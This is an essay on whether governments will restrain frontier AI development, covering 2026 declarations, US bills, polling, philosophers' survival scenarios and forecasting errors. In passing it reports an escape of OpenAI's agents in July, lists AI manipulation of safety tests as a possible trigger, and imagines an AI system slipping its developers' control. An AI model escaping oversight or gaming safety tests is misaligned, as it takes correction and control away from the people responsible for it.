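Many other governments want AI under firmer control. Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous work, calls the week a "groundswell". But Finland and Norway have no frontier developers to restrain, so they gave up little by supporting the declaration.

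On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it while it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 is a sensible forum because the United States and China both belong to it. None of these measures would limit how fast anyone may develop AI, but disclosure and independent checks would help governments enforce a limit later. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so for now Britain is asking other countries to agree to measures it has not put into law itself.

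### Congress and the voters

Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to pacing AI development, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

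None of these is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one. The Democrats won the November midterms, which may help, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it passed in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028.

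The public is more worried than its leaders. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September, one of five surveys that Our World in Data compares, found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

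These polls show that a politician could support restraint without offending most voters, but not that voters would reward it. The "somewhat concerned" group includes people who rarely think about AI, and neither question mentioned China, prices or jobs. It would be better to ask people whether the United States should slow down if China agreed to do the same, whether it should do so alone, and how much these views would affect their vote.

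### What philosophers think a ban would take

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. One is a ban on research into more capable AI, which they call a "cultural plateau". In the other three, scientific barriers stop progress, powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

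They see three obstacles to a ban. People don't agree that AI is an existential threat, governments and companies badly want its benefits, and each competitor bears only part of the risk it creates. They add that societies may come to depend on AI so heavily that further development becomes harder to resist. The first obstacle has shrunk since they wrote. They quote an interview in which Amodei said "we don't have an emergency", only a line on a graph that "weirdos like me believe in", but he now says the pace must slow, and most Americans tell pollsters they are worried. The other two obstacles remain, and dependence on AI has presumably grown.

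Cappelen and colleagues present probabilities for a ban as the views of imaginary characters, not as forecasts. If there is no scientific barrier, a pessimist gives a ban a 10% chance, a moderate optimist 50% and a strong optimist 90%. Another character considers a ban the most likely of the four ways to survive, but gives it only a 30% chance. This character puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 48%, which would rise to 68% if a ban were impossible.

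These numbers apply to a ban that has to protect humanity for a few thousand years, so they shouldn't be quoted as the odds of a pause. A ten-year agreement has to survive far fewer changes of government. The exercise does show that a ban can be unlikely and still account for much of someone's hope.

### How estimates go wrong

A useful forecast needs an exact question and a date. The incident channel of September 2026 may already count as an agreement on AI between the United States and China. A forecaster who counts it could still put the odds that the two countries will sign a treaty limiting the training of new models by 2030 at 2%. Two people who give very different odds of "an AI deal" may therefore be forecasting different things rather than disagreeing.

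Many people estimate the chance of a treaty by listing the necessary steps and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose Congress has to create a regulator with power over development, the president has to support using it, China has to agree to negotiate, the two countries have to settle on inspections, and both have to put the limits into force. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of a treaty is about 3% (0.5⁵). At 80% each, it is about 33%. The result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely.

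The estimate also depends on how many steps the forecaster divides the path into. Five steps at 80% each give a 33% chance overall. If the forecaster splits each step in two, each half should get about 89% to keep the same total. People rarely make this adjustment, and anyone who gives all ten steps 80% gets 11% instead.

The forecaster Nate Silver made a well-known estimate of this kind in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages probably has more support than people thought, so his odds at the later ones should be better. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

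The steps to an AI treaty are linked in the same way, because a shock could make all of them easier at once. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an accident that raises every step from 50% to 80%. The total is then

0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 12%.

A forecaster who first averages the chance of a single step gets 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59%, and then 0.59⁵, which is only 7%. Using 59% for every step is a mistake, because each success makes it more likely that the shock has happened. If every earlier step has succeeded, the second step has a 62% chance, and the later ones have 66%, 69% and 72%. Multiplying these four figures by the first step's 59% gives 12% again.

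| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Five steps at 50% each | 3% |
| Five steps at 80% each | 33% |
| 30% chance of a shock that raises each step from 50% to 80% | 12% |
| The same, but half of all shocks lower each step to 30% instead | 7% |
| Three separate routes, each as in the third row | 27% |

### Routes that a forecaster may leave out

The last row of the table gives the chance that at least one of three routes succeeds, because another common error is to estimate one route and treat the result as the chance of restraint by any route. The three routes share the same shock but are otherwise independent. If they were fully independent, the chance would be 32%. Real routes probably share more than a shock, since most need the same president's support, so adding routes raises the total by less than it seems.

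Still, a treaty that both countries sign willingly is only one possibility. Carlsmith warns against equating restraint with purely voluntary coordination, and describes a range that extends to limits one country imposes on everyone else. Between these extremes, a coalition might combine rewards and threats, as Amodei proposed for democracies in 2024. Coercion makes China's consent less essential but war more likely, so it increases the chance of restraint more than the chance of a good outcome.

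Wagman proposes that governments negotiate when to slow AI development and otherwise leave its speed alone. The triggers could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual growth in a developer's use of chips. Governments might find this easier to accept because they would give up nothing until a trigger was met. But they would then face the same temptation to cheat as under any other limit, and AI would be closer to the dangerous level.

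Cappelen and colleagues suggest that those in power could also ban further AI development because it threatens an order that favours them. Such a ban would require no concern for humanity, and it might appeal to a ruling party that fears losing control of its country. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine AI systems persuading people to stop developing AI, though a government would need good reason to trust such advice.

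### Today's politics as an anchor

Forecasters may also assign each step a probability of 50% or lower because they can't picture present leaders taking it. Carlsmith thinks people give too much weight to the current political climate and forget how much the world may change as AI becomes more powerful. Amodei's change of mind between January and September 2026 is an example of such a change.

Carlsmith borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI to show what governments can do when they feel threatened. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. This is good evidence that governments can make large efforts. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because the Allies were trying to outproduce an enemy, while an AI agreement would require rivals to produce less together.

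AI systems may also make restraint more feasible, for example by making an agreement easier to verify. Carlsmith accepts that this help has limits, since restraint depends more on human interests and decisions than technical safety research does. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan that doesn't allow harmless uses or say how safe development could resume, so the strictest plans may be the hardest to start.

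Politics can also shift away from restraint. A frightened electorate might demand that its country win the AI race, and a new president might abandon the dialogue with China. A forecaster who expects attitudes to change therefore needs a reason to think they will move towards restraint.

### Waiting for a convenient crisis

People most often cite an accident as the reason governments would try to coordinate restraint. In the third row of the table, about 80% of the futures that end in success include such a shock, so planners can be tempted to rely on one entirely.

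According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident might lead to a ban only if it is large, AI is clearly responsible, and there is no easy fix. Otherwise people will blame human error or correct one fault and carry on. A small accident is likely, but it is unlikely to change policy. Larger accidents would be more persuasive but are less likely. A near miss might be enough if it were frightening.

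The escape of OpenAI's agents in July partly fits this description. AI was clearly responsible, but the harm was modest, and the company could tighten its security and resume training within weeks. Speeches, draft bills and a hotline followed, but no limit on development, which is roughly what this account would predict.

Their historical examples are mixed. They say the Hindenburg disaster of 1937 ended airship development, but aeroplanes were about to replace airships on long routes anyway. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident did much to discourage new nuclear plants in the United States, where coal and gas could supply the electricity instead. They note that cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. None of their successful cases has lasted close to a thousand years, though that isn't evidence against a ten-year pause.

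A crisis may also push governments away from restraint. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by racing harder. A cyberattack by a Chinese AI system could have the same effect in Washington, even if the system's developers had lost control of it. If half of all shocks lowered the chance of each step to 30%, the 12% in the example would fall to about 7%.

Plan A also needs the crisis to come before 2029, but nobody can control when it happens, and the first unmistakable accident might kill everyone.

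People who count on accidents may even come to want them. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that saves a city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, nobody bans AI, and a stronger model destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that some safety research has a hidden downside, which is that it can prevent an accident that would have led to a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident leads to a ban. They don't say that people should let every accident happen, and they acknowledge that preventing one spares its victims and may barely change the odds of a ban. That is a strong reason to keep preventing accidents, because letting one happen would sacrifice lives for a political benefit that is only a guess. The sensible part of their advice is to have legislation and inspection plans ready, which would also be useful if governments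 acted without a crisis.

### Wachter and Carlsmith

Sandra Wachter and Joe Carlsmith seem to disagree about whether governments will try. Wachter, quoted by the Associated Press in September, says a slowdown is possible in theory but calls the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" because of "the current state of the world". Carlsmith calls thoroughgoing success "a live possibility" and thinks countries are decently likely to adopt domestic rules with real force as AI transforms more of life.

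Wachter and Carlsmith are closer than this suggests. Wachter is describing the present, and Carlsmith agrees that the lack of political will is the main bottleneck and counts the improbability of international restraint among his biggest concerns. They disagree about how much the present should count in a forecast of the next several years. Since Carlsmith wrote in March, attitudes have moved as he expected in the companies, in Congress and to some extent in Beijing. Binding limits on development have not followed, which supports Wachter's view.

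The Miami summit will probably be a poor test, because leaders who meet four times in a year are likely to announce something. A law that limits development would be better evidence for Carlsmith. Suppose an observer thinks Carlsmith and Wachter are equally likely to be right, and gives Congress a 40% chance of passing such a law by the end of 2027 if Carlsmith is right and 10% if Wachter is. A law would raise the observer's confidence in Carlsmith from 50% to 80%, but the lack of one by then would lower it only to 40%. Another year without a law is therefore weaker evidence against Carlsmith than sceptics may claim.

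Events between the two countries could be stronger evidence. If Washington and Beijing let each other's inspectors monitor even one large data centre, Wachter's judgment would look out of date, since both would have accepted a real intrusion. If an accident clearly worse than July's were followed by a year of only declarations and tighter chip controls, Carlsmith's expectation would be seriously weakened, because such an accident is supposed to change governments' minds.
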